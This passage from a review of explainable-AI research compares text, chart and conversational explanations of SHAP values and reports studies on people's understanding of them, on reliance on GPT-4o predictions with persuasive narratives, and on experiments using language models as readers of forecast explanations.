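| Type of question | Chart and note | Conversation about limits | Conversation and extra explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP chart, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
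| Curve, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Xuan and colleagues report that overall accuracy for SHAP charts rose from 49.3% to 76.0%. The separate scores in the table imply 44% and 72%, but the gain is about 27 percentage points either way.

This is some of the best evidence that text from a language model can improve people's understanding. The people who had the conversations may have become more inclined to answer "cannot tell", but that can't fully explain their higher scores, because they also did better on questions the chart could answer. Practice may also have helped, since they had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a conversation.

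The study doesn't show that an ordinary narrative would work as well, since no group received one. Most narratives describe the SHAP values, while these conversations also covered what the values can't show. A narrative could include a sentence on this, such as "These figures don't show what would happen if your income changed."

### Text, chart or both

Comparing a text with a chart is only fair if both contain the same information. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison for a model that predicts cancer risk. The study used a perturbation test that resets one feature at a time to a healthy patient's value, and presented the results either as a chart or as template text. It compared both with a SHAP chart, and the readers were members of the public and medical students.

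Overall, people felt they understood the perturbation results better than the SHAP values and trusted them more. But when Rago and colleagues looked at the two formats separately, only the text beat the SHAP chart. They conclude that the format often matters more than the explainer.

The text that people preferred is also easy to misread. In one example, the patient's predicted risk is 31.9%, and the text attributes an increase of 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. All six effects, including three smaller ones, add up to 108 points. Each number is correct for its own test, but a reader who takes them as shares of the 31.9% will be badly misled.

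None of these studies compares text alone, a chart alone and both together on people's understanding of attributions. Each leaves out at least one option:

| Study and measure | Text alone | Chart alone | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martens and colleagues, correct summary | 83.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
| Truss and colleagues, perceived understanding (out of 5) | not tested | 3.61 | 3.96 |
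| Xuan and colleagues, correct answers about SHAP | not tested | 49.3% | 76.0% |

In the last row, the text was a conversation that had ended before the test.

*Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) compares text alone, a chart alone and the two together, but its charts show how groups in a dataset overlap and don't explain a model. People answered more questions correctly with both formats than with text alone, and 57 of 83 preferred having both. They also took longer with text alone (2 minutes 45 seconds) than with the chart alone (2 minutes 3 seconds).

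Two other studies suggest that people use text and charts for different purposes. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026), 240 people answered questions about cause-and-effect diagrams, and narrative text was associated with a modest gain in accuracy. Another 24 people, who could browse freely, used the diagrams and numbers for an overview and turned to text when unsure about a detail. In *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026), 12 users of an app that estimates diabetes risk rated the text 4.50 out of 5 for clarity and the bar chart 3.75. Users with little schooling found the charts hard to understand and needed the text, while those with a background in accounting or business preferred the bar chart.

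For a refused loan applicant, the safest choice is probably a short text with a simple chart or table beside it. The text helps people who can't read the chart, and the chart lets others notice if the text is wrong about whether a factor helped or hurt the application.

### Following right and wrong predictions

Understanding an explanation doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw a narrative explaining it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

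The narratives made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral narrative than with no narrative. To see how both can be true, let $p$ be the share of predictions that are right, $r$ the share of right predictions that people follow, and $w$ the share of wrong predictions that they follow. With two possible answers, people's accuracy is

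$$\text{accuracy} = p\,r + (1-p)(1-w)$$

If 70% of the predictions are right, a narrative that raises both $r$ and $w$ by 10 percentage points raises accuracy by 7 − 3 = 4 points. A narrative that raises $r$ by 3 points and $w$ by 7 leaves accuracy unchanged. Marusich and colleagues found a pattern closer to the second case, with much of the extra reliance falling on wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation.

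Persuasive wording did not help either. About 30% of people did better than GPT-4o when they saw only its prediction, compared with 22.5% when they read persuasive narratives and 23.8% when they read extremely persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance.

GPT-4o made these predictions itself and wrote the narratives without any SHAP values. A narrative based on accurate attributions might give readers a better chance of spotting a bad prediction, for instance by revealing that the model relied on an irrelevant feature. The experiment still shows that a fluent explanation can make people follow a model more often without making their decisions more accurate.

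### Five experiments with language models as readers

The most direct test of texts based on SHAP values used language models as readers instead of people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) returned to the household electricity forecasts from their earlier study, in which similar texts had scored above 4 out of 5 for quality. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a text about 60 weekly forecasts. The same two models then made 2,730 judgments as readers in five experiments.

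In the first experiment, the readers had to guess whether the forecast's error was below 5%, between 5% and 15%, between 15% and 30%, or larger. The second repeated this task and added a control, a text about a different week. The third changed the three most influential inputs and asked whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. In the fourth, the readers studied five solved examples, with or without texts, and then guessed the size of the error for a new forecast that had no text. The table shows the share of correct answers:

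| Experiment | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Size of the error, right text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 2. Size of the error, text about another week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| 3. Effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Size of the error, after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the second experiment, the text about the wrong week did about as well as the text about the right week. Readers' confidence rose slightly with both, from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase for the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two texts did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence, whatever it contains. But the effect is small, and in the first experiment the text did not significantly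 change confidence.

Guessing the error is also a poor test of an explanation, because SHAP values show how the model arrived at its forecast, not how far the forecast is from the truth. In 29 of the 60 weeks, the error was between 5% and 15%, so a reader who always gave that answer would have scored 48.3%, more than any group in the first two experiments. Scores also varied between these experiments, although the task was the same. Readers with the SHAP values, the model's accuracy figures and the right text scored 39.2% in the first and 47.9% in the second.

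Only the third experiment tests whether a reader can predict what the model will do. Its result somewhat favours the text, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.79 to 2.37. The text could have lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a fifth, or it could have more than doubled them. For the fourth experiment, the interval is 0.75 to 4.61. The experiments were too small to detect anything but a large benefit, so these results don't show that the texts were useless.

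Human readers could also respond very differently from language models. In every comparison, the models already had the SHAP values, which they can read without help, so a text that restated them added little. Many of the people in Martens and colleagues' survey could not read a SHAP plot, and the texts are meant for readers like them. But people may be more easily swayed by fluent writing, as Feldhus and colleagues' results on news items suggest. Lukassen and colleagues also used only two models, both older, and data from a single household.

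### How an accurate text can hide a bad input

The fifth experiment produced the only significant effect on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the record of past consumption, making it too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. They ran the forecasting model and SHAP again on the corrupted data and had new texts written about the results. The readers then had to decide whether each forecast was reliable:

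| Answered "unreliable" | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Clean inputs | 5.0% | 1.7% |

With a text, readers caught half as many of the corrupted forecasts as without one, but they also raised fewer false alarms about the clean ones. In Lukassen and colleagues' analysis, the odds of answering "unreliable" fell by a factor of about three for both kinds of forecast, though the drop for clean forecasts could be due to chance. The texts therefore seem to have made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, rather than worse at telling corrupted forecasts from clean ones.

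Whether this does harm depends on how common bad inputs are and how much damage they do. If 1% of 10,000 forecasts had corrupted inputs, the text would lead readers to miss 15 more of them but raise about 330 fewer false alarms. That might be a good trade for household electricity, but perhaps not for a hospital model, where a missed fault could lead to the wrong treatment.

The result matters because these texts were meant to describe the SHAP values faithfully, and the SHAP values described what the model did with the corrupted data. Suppose the record for a January week wrongly shows very low consumption in the weeks before. The text might then read, "The forecast is low mainly because recent consumption was low." This sentence agrees with the SHAP table and is true of the model, so it would pass every check on signs, ranks and values. But it also makes a bad forecast sound sensible, and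 neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-R1 had been asked to look for unusual inputs.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest placing a separate warning before the text when the inputs look unlike the model's training data, but they did not test one. The warning would have to account for the season, because consumption that is far too low for January may be normal for July.
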